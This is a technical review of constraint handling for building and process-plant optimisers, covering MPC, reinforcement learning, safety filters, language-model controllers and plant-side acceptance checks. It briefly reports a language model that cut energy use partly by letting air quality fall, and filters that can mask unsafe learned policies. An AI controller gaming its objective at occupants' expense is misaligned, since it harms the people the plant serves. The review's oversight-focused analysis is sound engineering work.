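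Every hard controller still broke the limits, because a test could begin with the house already too warm and no controller could cool it. Since zero violation was impossible, the learners' weights climbed to the maximum in every run, and the 30% figure mostly reflects the choice of 100 as that maximum. The 7% figure for MPC depends less on the chosen penalty, since raising it from 100 to 1,000 changed energy use by only 0.7%. Between a weight of 2 and the hard version, MPC used about 13 kWh more electricity for each Kelvin-hour of violation it avoided, compared with well under 1 kWh at lower weights. Even so, hard MPC used 8% less energy than the conventional controller, which had 59 Kelvin-hours of violation. These results come from one house with perfect weather forecasts.

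*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compares MPC with comfort as a hard constraint to MPC with comfort as a proportional penalty. Both versions used the same model and solver and differed only in how they handled comfort. They were tested in the simulator of the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition in which one controller must run commercial buildings that its designers have not seen. The competition's score gives comfort a weight of 0.6, and energy cost and carbon emissions 0.2 each. The tests covered 30 training scenarios and then 48 new buildings. In the table, lower numbers are better.

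| Treatment of comfort | Training: comfort loss | Training: energy and carbon | New: comfort loss | New: energy and carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 0.16 | 8.34 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| Penalty 100,000 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| Penalty 10,000 | 0.16 | 8.32 | 1.10 | 10.39 |
| Penalty 3,000 | 1.04 | 8.10 | 44.75 | 8.21 |
| Penalty 1,000 | 137.5 | 4.64 | 629.0 | 1.89 |

A penalty of 10,000 performed best on the training buildings, slightly better than the hard constraint. On the new buildings its total score was 3.9% worse, and in Phoenix 11.6% worse, because the shadow price differs between buildings and climates. With a penalty of 3,000, energy and carbon on the new buildings fell by 22%, which would look like a success from the energy figures alone, but the comfort loss rose to 76 times its former level.

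The penalty can also be the right choice when the people affected care less about a limit than about what is given up to keep it. Chen and colleagues put the shadow price of comfort at about 0.15 in the competition's units, a quarter of the official weight. When they rescored the same runs with comfort worth less than 0.15, a suitable penalty beat the hard constraint by up to 28%.

The team also trained a learning algorithm, PPO, in three ways. With a fixed penalty, it never learned to keep the rooms comfortable, even though the penalty's weight was high enough in theory. With a Lagrangian penalty, it did poorly early on but had the best total score after three million steps. The third version used a model to move each action to the nearest one predicted to keep the rooms in their band. It kept the rooms comfortable from the start, but its energy use got worse with long training, for reasons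 the team could not identify. The team did only two long runs of each version, so the ranking is tentative.

A hard constraint increased energy use by 7% in the Brussels house but by almost nothing in Chen's study, because the two studies compared it with different penalties. A weight of 2 in the Brussels house left some violation that more heating could remove, while Chen's penalty of 10,000 had already removed nearly all violation on the training buildings. Both studies found that a hard constraint behaves like a very large penalty, so an owner gains nothing by tuning the weight for limits that protect people or equipment.

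For ordinary comfort, a weight is also hard to agree on. Luo and colleagues tried to get penalty values from the people running the plants and found it very difficult. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (Shi and Jones, 2026) instead lets the user set an allowance for violation. At each step, the controller adds the allowance to a running balance and subtracts the violation that occurred. A surplus loosens the temperature limits, up to a maximum, and violation beyond the allowance tightens them again. With an allowance of 0.005 Kelvin-hours per 15-minute step, or about half a Kelvin-hour a day, a simulated building used 31.9% less energy and had 36.2% less violation than under its default controller. In three six-day tests in an occupied home, violations stayed close to or below the allowance. This method works well for comfort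 limits but not for limits that prevent freezing, because an average permits an occasional large violation.

### When nothing is permitted

If no action can satisfy a hard constraint, the controller has nothing to send. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes this as expected when a simplified model controls a real process, because of disturbances, model errors and errors in estimating the plant's state. Another controller must then take over, as BCOOLER's conventional sequence did.

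The usual remedy is a slack variable, an extra quantity *s* that the optimiser may use to loosen the limit at a price:

temperature ≤ 45 + *s*, with *s* ≥ 0 and a cost of *w* × *s*

With a large enough *w*, *s* stays at zero whenever the limit can be kept. When it can't, for example on a Monday morning after a hot weekend, the optimiser still returns a solution, one that brings the temperature as close to the limit as possible. This is the best argument for penalties, and it applies even to limits the owner considers absolute. Chen and colleagues used a similar rule for their hard constraint, minimising the violation first and the cost second.

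The slack can also have an upper limit. In a process example, *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) lets a product's concentration exceed 2.4 mol/L for a penalty, but never by more than a fixed amount. With this upper limit, the problem can again have no solution, so the plant still needs a fallback. The paper also warns that softened limits on predictions do not guarantee how a plant with disturbances will behave.

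Someone must also decide which limit to relax when several conflict. *Algorithms for Finding Compatible Constraints in Receding-Horizon Control of Dynamical Systems* (2023) ranks the soft constraints by their shadow prices and drops the highest first, until a solution exists. This finds a workable set quickly, but the limit with the highest shadow price may be the one that protects the clinic. The owner should rank the limits by harm and let the software choose only among those of equal importance. Action constraints need no slack. If no value satisfies them all, someone has to rewrite them.

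### How far inside the limit

The margin, or back-off, between an observation constraint and the physical limit has to cover both sensor error and prediction error. The response time determines how far ahead to measure the prediction error. If a correction takes 15 minutes to show at the thermometer, the margin has to cover the error in predictions 15 minutes ahead, even if the optimiser sends commands every five minutes.

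Suppose a clinic's cooling coils cannot cope with water above 47 °F. The thermometer may be wrong by 0.5 °F. Logged data show that 99% of predictions are within 0.3 °F at five minutes and within 1.0 °F at fifteen. A correction takes fifteen minutes, so the constraint should be

47 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 45.5 °F

The figures in this example are invented. Engineers sometimes combine independent errors as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives a margin of 1.1 °F instead of 1.5 °F. That is too optimistic for a thermometer, because one that is out of calibration can be wrong by the same amount all summer. Luo and colleagues found that a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, so an allowance of 0.5 °F may also be too small.

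BCOOLER calculated its safety margin from the predictions of ten neural networks trained on the same data. It added the standard deviation of the predictions to their average and compared the sum with the limit. With a limit of 45 °F, an average prediction of 44.4 °F would pass if the standard deviation were 0.5 °F, but not if it were 0.7 °F. This widens the margin where the predictions differ, but if the training data came from a faulty thermometer, all ten networks can make the same wrong prediction, and the margin will not reflect the error.

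Measured errors are a better basis for the margin. In *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response*, Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026) ran their model on recorded data, sorted its prediction errors by size at each forecast horizon, and chose a margin large enough to cover 99% of new cases. With 199 recorded errors, this margin is the second largest of them, and with fewer than 99 the method can't give a margin. The method also assumes that future errors will resemble the recorded ones, so engineers should recalculate the margin after recalibrating a sensor or cleaning a heat exchanger.

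In their simulated block of flats, the permitted band was 19–24 °C. The margin for MPC at each end of the band was 1.1 °C at 15 minutes and 2.35 °C at an hour, by which point the remaining band was 0.3 °C wide. The margins cut MPC's violations over a cold week from 15.3 to 0.09 kelvin-hours and raised the electricity bill by 2.9%. They also eliminated the violations of two learned controllers, which had been 55 and 277 kelvin-hours, and raised their bills by about 25%. Much of that increase came from heating the flats properly, since the earlier bills were low partly because the rooms were outside the band. The team had also chosen settings that pushed the learned controllers towards the limits.

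A margin can become so wide that no temperature is permitted. When Xu and colleagues extended the prediction to two hours, only 4 of 80 versions of one learned controller still had a permitted temperature. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) combines its margins with slack for this reason.

Margins reduce performance only slightly where the plant touches its limit briefly. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (2026) placed a margin of 13 K below an 800 K limit, enough to cover 95% of the model's errors. In one run the temperature peaked at 799.5 K, so almost the whole margin was necessary, but average laser power changed by less than 0.5% because the heating was at its limit only at the peaks of an oscillation.

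A chiller plant may stay at its limit for hours. At the earlier figure of 6 kWh per degree each hour, the clinic's 1.5 °F margin adds 9 kW during that time, a little over 2% of the plant's consumption. If the optimiser would otherwise save 9%, the margin cancels about a quarter of the saving. Replacing the thermometer with one accurate to 0.2 °F would let the constraint rise by 0.3 °F and save 1.8 kW, or 7,200 kWh over 4,000 hours at the limit. That electricity would probably cost many times the price of the thermometer.

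## Choosing an optimisation method that keeps to the constraints

Some optimisers enforce a limit such as 45.5 °F by predicting the result of each candidate setpoint and rejecting any that would cross the limit. Others learn during training to stay away from the limit, then send setpoints without predicting their results. The difference matters mainly for observation constraints, where either the prediction or the learned behaviour can be wrong. Both kinds of optimiser can check action constraints exactly.

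### Predicting and filtering

BCOOLER had less than a minute to turn each new set of measurements into twelve commands. It first listed candidate sets of commands. Even a coarse grid, with four values of each continuous setpoint in every combination, would have given about ten million candidates, so the software added one setpoint at a time and discarded any value that broke an action constraint before adding the next. This typically left around 100,000 combinations, and the software took a random sample if there were more. Most of the values it tried were close to the current setpoint, to allow fine adjustments, and a few were further away.

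Ten neural networks then predicted each candidate's effects over the next 15 minutes. Each network took in 50 measurements and the 12 commands, and predicted the plant's energy use and, for each of the 24 observation constraints, the highest or lowest reading of the relevant sensor. All ten had the same structure and were trained on the same data, but they started from different random weights and went through the data in different orders. Their predictions therefore tended to agree except where data were scarce.

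BCOOLER then rejected any candidate whose average prediction plus one standard deviation was over the limit. In an invented case with a 45 °F limit on the supply water, two candidates might compare like this:

| Candidate | Predicted power | Highest temperature predicted | Plus one standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper | 394 kW | 44.6 ± 0.6 °F | 45.2 °F | Rejected |
| Dearer | 397 kW | 44.2 ± 0.5 °F | 44.7 °F | Accepted |

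BCOOLER added one standard deviation to each candidate's predicted energy use too, and normally sent the accepted candidate with the lowest total. About 5% of commands were experiments, for which it chose at random among the accepted candidates, favouring those that might save energy and for which the networks' predictions differed. Experiments therefore had to pass the same filter as ordinary commands, but they took the plant towards conditions where the networks had the least data and the filter was least reliable.

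One standard deviation is a thin margin. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution and the standard deviation is accurate, a candidate that only just passes has about a 16% chance of breaking the limit. For the two candidates in the table, the chances are 25% and 5%. The cheapest candidate that passes will often only just pass, so the 16% figure matters in practice. A margin of 2.33 standard deviations would cut the chance to 1%, but the more expensive candidate would then fail too, and a candidate would need a predicted temperature of 43.8 °F or lower to pass.

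The standard deviation may also understate the real error, because all ten networks can make the same mistake. If the real errors had a standard deviation of 1.0 °F where the networks' predictions had one of only 0.5 °F, a candidate that barely passed would break the limit 31% of the time. Luo and colleagues do not report comparing the networks' disagreement with their actual errors. An owner can check this by counting in the logs how often the temperature rose above the average prediction plus one standard deviation. If it did so much more than 16% of the time, the margin is too small.

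Choosing the best of 100,000 predictions makes the effect of prediction errors worse, because it favours candidates that look good by mistake. A candidate whose temperature the networks underestimate is more likely to pass than one whose temperature they overestimate. Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026), in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, found a related problem in a simulated four-zone ventilation system. They compared a trained network's estimates of the long-term value of 470 actions with full simulations of each. The correlation was 0.9995, but the network picked the best action in only 7 of 30 situations. It could tell a good situation from a bad one, but a controller has to compare different actions in the same situation. An owner should therefore ask a vendor how well the model predicts the effect of changing a setpoint while everything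 else stays the same.

On the live plants, BCOOLER kept to its observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. The installation also used handwritten rules for starting and stopping chillers, so this result doesn't show that the filter would have been enough by itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

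### Model predictive control

MPC also predicts before each decision, but it plans a series of moves instead of sorting through a list of possible moves. It keeps to an observation constraint only if its model, forecasts and estimate of the plant's current state are accurate enough and the calculation finishes in time.

The simulated house in Brussels shows how much this involves even for a small building. Liebeskind and colleagues' model had five temperatures, including those of the walls and the floor, which no sensor measured, so the controller had to estimate them from the room temperature and the heat pump's output. The team fitted the model to two weeks of data and checked it on the next two, when its typical error in room temperature was 0.25 °C. The controller also received exact forecasts of the weather and of the heat from the occupants. Real controllers don't get these, so the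 simulated controller's good record on comfort is close to a best case.

In two cold test periods, MPC usually offered a better combination of energy use and comfort than the learning controllers, but one of them, SAC, did better than MPC in the mildest period. Unlike MPC, the learning controllers did not receive the forecast of heat from the occupants.

Model predictive control (MPC) took about 4 seconds per decision on average and 6.3 seconds at most. The team kept the maximum low by stopping any single calculation after 2 seconds and using the best plan found so far. Deciding when to switch machines on and off is the hardest part of the calculation, and in the worst case computing time grows exponentially with the length of the plan. A plant with several chillers, towers and pumps has many more of these decisions than a house with one heat pump. The software therefore needs a time limit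 and a rule for what to send to the equipment when time runs out.

Models also go out of date. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that lose capacity over months or years as dirt and scale build up on their heat exchangers, then recover immediately after cleaning. BCOOLER retrained its networks every day, which would pick up such changes gradually, but someone has to refit a fixed MPC model. Even so, MPC has long been used in chemical plants and, according to *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), in data-centre chiller plants.

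### Constrained reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement-learning systems train a network, called a policy, that turns measurements directly into setpoints. Once trained, the policy doesn't search through candidate setpoints, and there is usually no prediction to compare with the limit, so the policy has to learn the limit during training.

The Lagrangian method does this by adjusting the price of violations during training:

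new price = old price + *η* × (average violation − allowance)

Here *η* sets how quickly the price changes, and the price stays between zero and a chosen maximum.

The method controls an average over the training runs, so it doesn't limit the violation on any particular afternoon. If the allowance is one degree-hour a week, a policy can meet it over a year by having no violations for 51 weeks and then running the water 4 °F too warm for 13 hours during a heatwave. That might be acceptable in an office, but not in a clinic.

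Results also vary by chance between training runs. Liebeskind and colleagues trained each of their Lagrangian controllers five times with different random seeds. For both algorithms, the standard deviation of the total violation was about half the average. If an owner retrains a policy after testing it, the earlier test therefore doesn't show how well the new version will keep to the constraints.

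Some researchers try to prove that a policy is safe after training it. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) did this for eight simulated houses in Morocco, where rooms should stay between 20 and 26 °C. They estimated how strongly the next temperature depends on the present temperatures, the weather and the setpoints, and multiplied each sensitivity by the largest gap between neighbouring points in their data. The products added up to 0.997 °C, the most that the next temperature in an unrecorded situation should differ from that in a similar recorded one. They subtracted this from the 3 °C between the midpoint of the comfort band and its limits, and reported a certified safety margin of 2.003 °C.

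The proof has several weak points. The sensitivities are estimated from data, as the paper acknowledges, and conditions outside the recorded range could be further from any recorded point than the calculation allows. The proof also requires every recorded temperature to be at least 0.997 °C inside the band, which means between about 21 and 25 °C, but the paper reports only that temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C.

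The paper's headline results come from three different policies. One cut energy use by 27.6% but had at least one room outside the band 37.8% of the time. Another had violations 15.4% of the time, compared with 46.6% under the conventional rules, but cut energy use by only 2.4%. The certificate applies to a third policy, which the team retrained with 99% of the weight on comfort. The paper gives no energy figure for that policy. A buyer who reads about large savings and certified safety should ask whether the same policy achieved both.

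There is less evidence from live buildings. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran each method for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. Their learning controller penalised discomfort but had no Lagrangian adjustment. The two methods saved similar amounts of energy, and the learning controller took less engineering work, about two days instead of five once the instruments were in place. But it kept the house cooler, especially at first, and the occupants reported discomfort three times, while MPC kept comfort acceptable.

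The learning controller also learned that sunshine cools the house, which is physically impossible. One likely reason is that it planned heating power but could send only thermostat setpoints, so the power used sometimes differed greatly from the plan. It learned from this difference as though the house had caused it.

### Learning from logged data only

An owner who doesn't want software experimenting on a live plant may prefer to train it on existing records, an approach called offline reinforcement learning. This avoids the risk during training but creates another, because the records show only what the old controller did. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes this problem in data centres, where fixed rules produce logs covering few combinations of conditions and actions. If the chilled-water setpoint stayed at 44 °F all year, the log doesn't show what happens at 47 °F.

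BCOOLER's team trained networks on logs from a conventional controller that had kept many of its commands constant. The networks learned to predict future temperatures and energy use from the plant's current state, without using the commands. These predictions were accurate because the commands made little difference in the logged data. Such a network is useless for choosing setpoints, since it predicts nearly the same result for all of them.

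The team found the fault by changing one command at a time in the model and checking whether the predicted response made sense. With two chillers running at low load, for example, switching one off should reduce energy use. They built a few dozen such checks from engineering knowledge and plant data, and used the combined score to decide whether to install a new model. They also cut the measurements from 176 to 50 so that the effects of the commands would stand out, accepting somewhat worse predictions on ordinary data. Some relationships still didn't appear until they trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, which meant leaving out about ten times as much data from the conventional controller.

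Mulayim and colleagues noticed something similar. Some versions of their model predicted room temperature better than the one they chose, but simulating an hour at full heat showed that these versions seriously underestimated the effect of heating. The team's training data had mostly constant setpoints, whereas the data for the MPC model included regular night-time reductions, which showed how the house responded. In both live projects, the model with the smallest prediction error was a poor guide to the effect of a command.

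Offline methods usually steer the optimiser away from actions that are rare in the log. This makes it more cautious but also keeps it close to the old controller, where there may be little to save. Physical knowledge can help the model to extrapolate. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* discusses models constrained never to predict a fall in cooling power when the heat load or coolant flow rises. This constraint fixes the direction of the effect but not its size, so a model can satisfy it and still underestimate how much warmer the water will get.

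Before considering this approach, an owner should check the log to see how often each setpoint changed and over what range. A planned trial in which operators move a setpoint in small steps within its safe band may be more useful than another year of data recorded at a constant setpoint.

### Filters that correct a proposed action

A safety filter sits between an optimiser and the plant. If a model predicts that a proposed setpoint will violate a constraint, the filter replaces it with the nearest setpoint that the model predicts to be safe. This kind of filter can work with a policy that proposes just one action, because it changes unsafe proposals, whereas BCOOLER's filter only rejected them.

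Suppose a policy proposes a chiller setpoint of 46 °F, the supply-water limit is 45 °F, and the model predicts that the supply water will peak 0.6 °F above the setpoint. The filter lowers the setpoint to 44.4 °F. If the water actually peaks 1.2 °F above the setpoint, it reaches 45.6 °F and breaks the limit. Because the filter makes the smallest possible change, it tends to put the plant exactly on the predicted limit, where any error in the unsafe direction causes a violation. The filter therefore needs the same margin for prediction error as any other method.

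Control barrier functions restrict how quickly the plant may approach a limit, typically to a fixed fraction of the remaining distance at each step. If a gas well is at 180 bar, must not fall below 170 bar, and the fraction is one-fifth, the first step may lower the pressure by up to 2 bar and the next by up to 1.6 bar. After ten of the largest allowed steps, the pressure is still about 1 bar above the limit. A predictive safety filter instead checks that, after the proposed action, some series of moves would still keep the plant within its limits. This suits slow equipment, where a violation may become unavoidable well before it occurs.

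Correcting a controller's actions seems to work better than relying on penalties in training. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a cooling controller that learned by imitation and then had its actions corrected. It had far fewer thermal violations than a version trained with penalties and still saved substantial power. The survey adds that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. The main weakness of this approach is the model used to correct actions. *Q-DASC* (2026) argues that the safety argument depends on the accuracy of this model, which in buildings is wrong in some conditions.

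A filter can also hide a bad policy. Suppose two policies each send 288 sets of setpoints a day, and the filter corrects three of the first policy's sets and 200 of the second's. If neither policy's corrected setpoints cause a violation, a report that counts only violations makes the two look equally safe. But the filter is determining most of the second policy's setpoints, and an error in the filter's model could cause harm in any of those 200 corrections. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) therefore proposes reporting violations both before and after correction, and testing the policy with the filter switched off. The test without the filter should be run in a simulator.

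### Language models that propose setpoints

A large language model can act as an optimiser by reading the plant's measurements as text and writing setpoints. Because it already has some general engineering knowledge, it may need little or no training on the particular plant. Most of the research is still done in simulation. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies published up to March 2026, about half of them on building energy modelling rather than control. Only four had evidence from a pilot or better, and none reported sustained use. The reviewers judged three ready for near-term trials and none ready for industry to adopt. One system they describe set temperatures in a real office, using heat maps of the room, sensor readings and comments from the occupants.

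In the four-zone simulation by Shioda and colleagues, GPT-5 cut electricity use over five summer days by 6.8–7.4% compared with a strong set of conventional rules, though it commanded dampers, a valve and a fan directly instead of choosing setpoints. But it brought in less outdoor air and kept carbon dioxide within its limit less often, so some of the saving may have come from letting air quality fall. An ordinary reinforcement-learning controller saved only 4.5%, but it improved both temperature and carbon dioxide compliance.

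The team also tried to train a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, that could run on site. Training did not improve its control, and its predictions of temperature and carbon dioxide were unreliable both before and after. In a separate test, the models had to predict the effect of moving one piece of equipment. GPT-5 succeeded in three of the four cases and gpt-oss-20b in none. Both are older models now, and newer ones may do better. An owner can test any model in the same way before trusting it with a setpoint.

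Small language models can do badly without training. In *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters was 39.5% accurate on a temperature-control task before training. A second program checked each answer and could reprompt the model for another. After training, the small model averaged a reprompt rate of 0.38, higher than the larger models in the comparison.

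Most of these systems therefore put ordinary software around the model. *ThermoLLM* (2026) uses a language model to choose the heating and cooling setpoints of five simulated zones every 15 minutes. The software rejects badly formatted answers, missing values and anything outside the limits, and instead uses fallback setpoints that are always within the permitted range. This guarantees that the action constraints are met, but not the room temperature, because the heating may be too weak to reach a valid setpoint of 20 °C.

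Repeatability is another problem. Neubauer and colleagues cite a system of several language-model agents whose recommendations varied from one run to the next, so a test that passes once may fail the next time. They see better near-term uses for language models in tidying up sensor names, answering operators' questions from manuals, and explaining the decisions of a conventional optimiser. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated test bed for reinforcement learning and language-model agents in liquid-cooled data centres, sets out a sensible route to live use. The software starts in simulation, then moves to a small physical test rig, then to a real data centre where its decisions are only logged, and finally to supervised control of non-critical equipment. The rig and the later stages were still plans when the paper appeared.

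### Comparing the methods

| Method | Data needed | What keeps the plant within an observation limit | Time per decision | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict and filter | Weeks of plant data with varied setpoints | A prediction for each candidate | Under a minute (BCOOLER) | Good: the log can show prediction, margin and limit |
| MPC | Two to four weeks for a simple house model, plus forecasts | A prediction for the whole plan | About 4 seconds (one house) | Good: the model's parameters have physical meanings |
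| Constrained reinforcement learning | Usually a simulator | An average achieved in training | 22 microseconds (same house) | Poor: a setpoint with no prediction |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Logs in which the setpoints varied | Caution about unfamiliar actions | Similar to other learned policies | Fair: engineers can test the response to one setpoint at a time |
| Safety filter | A model of the limited measurements | A prediction for the corrected action | One extra check or calculation | Good: the log can show each correction |
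| Language model | A written description of the plant | Only the checks around it | Varies; simulations used steps of 5 or 15 minutes | Mixed: readable reasons that may be wrong |

The data requirements differ more than the table shows. BCOOLER collected about 10,000 examples in a month. Each learning controller for the Brussels house trained on 1.2 million 15-minute steps, or about 34 years of operation. No owner can collect that much data from a real building, so the policy has to be trained in a simulator, and any difference between the simulator and the plant becomes an error in the policy.

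Computing time should rarely decide the choice of method. In the Brussels house, a learned policy was about 200,000 times faster than MPC, but both ran well within the 15-minute control step. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that room temperature and carbon dioxide levels change slowly enough to allow several minutes for a calculation. Speed matters more where the software replaces a local controller, which a setpoint optimiser does not do.

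Ease of audit should count for more than it usually does. Mulayim and colleagues could see that their controller had learned the wrong effect of sunshine because the model had a parameter for that effect, and its value was negative. In an ordinary neural network, the same mistake would be spread across thousands of weights. A language model's written explanation is easier to read than either, but it can sound plausible even when the prediction is bad. It may also be incomplete. The version of GPT-5 that Shioda and colleagues used gave only a summary of its reasoning, while they could log the smaller model's reasoning in full.

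For limits that protect people or equipment, the owner should choose a method that makes and records a prediction before each command. MPC suits a process unit that already has a good model. Predicting and filtering suits a chiller plant that has many sensors but no model, provided the plant can tolerate some weeks of careful experiments. A learned policy or a language model can still propose the setpoints, but a filter with its own tested model should determine the final command, and the owner should judge the installation by the quality of that model. Where the limits affect only comfort or the energy bill, a learned policy without a filter may be good enough.

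## Checking setpoints at the plant and falling back safely

The plant control system should test every setpoint again before applying it, whatever method chose it. This acceptance check can catch errors that the optimiser's filter misses, such as a command that arrives late or one for a chiller that an operator has since switched off. If the check runs on separate software, it also keeps working when the optimiser is faulty.

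### One command, test by test

Suppose a chiller plant's water-temperature setpoint is 42 °F and the optimiser sends a new setpoint of 46 °F. The range below is the one BCOOLER used for its chillers, and the rest of the example is invented.

| Test | The command passes if | The 46 °F command |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | It comes from the optimiser's account, which may write to this setpoint | Passes |
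| Age | The measurements behind it are less than 10 minutes old | Passes, at 2 minutes |
| Range | It is between 40 and 52 °F | Passes |
| Rate | It is within 0.5 °F of the setpoint in force | Fails, at 4 °F |
| Mode | The chiller is in service, and the value suits the present cooling mode | Not reached |
| Local constraints | It is safe with the present flows and other setpoints | Not reached |

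The plant control system rejects the command, although 46 °F is an ordinary setpoint for this chiller and the command passed the optimiser's own rate check. An hour earlier, the fallback sequence took over and lowered the setpoint from 45.5 to 42 °F. The optimiser still has 45.5 °F in memory, so its check calculates a step of only 0.5 °F. The plant's check catches the mistake because it uses the setpoint in force and calculates the actual step of 4 °F.

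The plant could instead have cut the change to half a degree and applied 42.5 °F. That would be harmless for a single setpoint, but a set of commands may be safe only as a whole. If the optimiser warms the water and raises the flow to compensate, and the plant reduces only the flow change, the building runs with a combination whose effects no model has predicted. Rejecting the whole set and keeping the old values is usually safer. A plant that does alter commands, as BCOOLER's could, should send back the values it applied so that the optimiser doesn't learn from setpoints the equipment never used.

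The age test should use the time of the measurements, not the time of the message. BCOOLER filled short gaps in a sensor's data with an earlier reading, so a new command could be based partly on older data. Each command should include the time of the oldest reading used to produce it.

A range test with wide limits stops very few errors. At one BCOOLER site, the condenser-water flow could be anything from 700 to 5,400 US gallons a minute. If an optimiser calculates 1,000 gallons a minute but sends the figure in litres, 3,785, the command passes the range test and the pumps are set to almost four times the right flow. A rate test would probably stop that command. Luo and colleagues found a similar mismatch in practice, with sensors whose units differed from those in the constraint definitions.

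The mode test is necessary because the optimiser may send commands that don't apply to the plant's current mode. BCOOLER always sent all twelve commands, whether the plant was using its compressors or free cooling, and the plant ignored the irrelevant ones. The local constraints cover combinations of setpoints, such as very cold water at a low flow.

After the plant accepts a command, interlocks and the machine's own cut-outs still protect the equipment. They respond to the equipment's actual state and do not test the setpoint, so they work even when every earlier test has passed a bad command, although this places one more demand on the protection. For example, an interlock might keep a chiller from starting until a switch detects flowing water.

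None of the tests in the table predicts the result of a command. An optimiser that raises the setpoint by 0.5 °F every five minutes will go from 42 to 46 °F in 40 minutes and pass the rate test every time. If 46 °F water is too warm for the building, only a check on the measured temperatures will show it.

### Google's 2018 design

BCOOLER grew out of a system Google was already running in several of its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the earlier system's five-minute cycle. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The software picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies safety constraints written by the data-centre operators. It sends those actions to the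 data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before applying them.

Gamble and Gao call this two-layer verification, and it is one of eight safety mechanisms they list. The software also estimates its uncertainty and discards low-confidence actions before sending anything. Google continuously monitors for constraint violations, and the cloud software stays in constant communication with the plant. If the software violates a constraint, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Conventional rules are available as a backup, and a human override takes precedence over any AI action.

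Google also restricted the software's operating range, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen it later. This restriction may have done as much for safety as anything on the list. Cooling efficiency still rose from 12% above the historical baseline at launch to around 30% above it nine months later. The company's post does not define the neutral state or count the rejected commands and failovers. It is good evidence that Google ran this design live for months, but it doesn't show how well each mechanism worked.

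The BCOOLER paper, published four years later, gives much more detail about a closely related system, whose core algorithm Luo and colleagues describe as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The new sites were harder to control because they had several chillers, far more constraints, and cooling demand that changed with the number of people in the buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was not predictive control. The BCOOLER paper partly resolves this question, but the acceptance check tests a setpoint the same way however the software chose it.

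### Which command takes priority in a building

A schedule, an operator, a service technician and the optimiser may all write to the same setpoint in a building. Many buildings use the BACnet communication protocol, which resolves such conflicts by priority. The OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* explains that a point that uses this scheme has 16 slots, with 1 as the highest priority. The equipment follows the highest-priority slot that contains a value, or a default if all the slots are empty. The standard's list of uses, reproduced in Chipkin's *What is a BACnet priority array?*, assigns slots 1 and 2 to protecting life, 5 to critical equipment control, 6 to minimum on and off times, and 8 to manual commands from an operator.

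An owner could give the optimiser level 10 and the fallback sequence level 16, with these results:

| Slot | Normal running | Operator steps in | Optimiser released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, operator | Empty | 43 °F | Empty |
| 10, optimiser | 45 °F | 45 °F | Empty |
| 16, fallback sequence | 42 °F | 42 °F | 42 °F |
| **Setpoint in force** | 45 °F | 43 °F | 42 °F |

The fallback sequence keeps writing its own setpoint, so a value is ready when the optimiser's slot becomes empty. According to Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, a program empties a slot by writing a "null" value to it. A crashed optimiser can't do this, so its last setpoint of 45 °F would stay in slot 10 and override the fallback sequence's 42 °F until something else cleared it. Beckhoff also warns that a command with no stated priority goes to level 16. The fallback sequence in this example uses that level, so if the optimiser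 left out the priority, the two would keep overwriting each other.

Some setpoints have no priority slots. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains that physical outputs always have them, but stored values, which may include setpoints, have them only if the manufacturer provided them. Without priority slots, each new write replaces the last. If an operator enters 43 °F, the optimiser's next command will overwrite it within five minutes. The engineer should check that every setpoint on the hazard list has priority slots before promising operators an override.

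The priority scheme also doesn't restrict who may write at each level. The developer usually assigns the levels, so an optimiser mistakenly configured to write at level 1 would take priority over the operator and every equipment rule. A gateway between the optimiser and the building system should refuse any command the optimiser sends at a higher priority than agreed.

### Requests from outside a process plant

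Process plants face the same problem when an optimiser runs outside the distributed control system. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has published two recommendations on it, NE 194 (dated November 2024) and NE 178 (dated March 2025).

Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* lists the steps of the "verification of request" described in NE 178 as authentication and authorisation, verification, mapping, acceptance, and mapping verification. Pakala and Diedrich worked from a draft of NE 178 in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* and built a demonstration in which an outside application sends a plant a request to shut off a tank's water supply.

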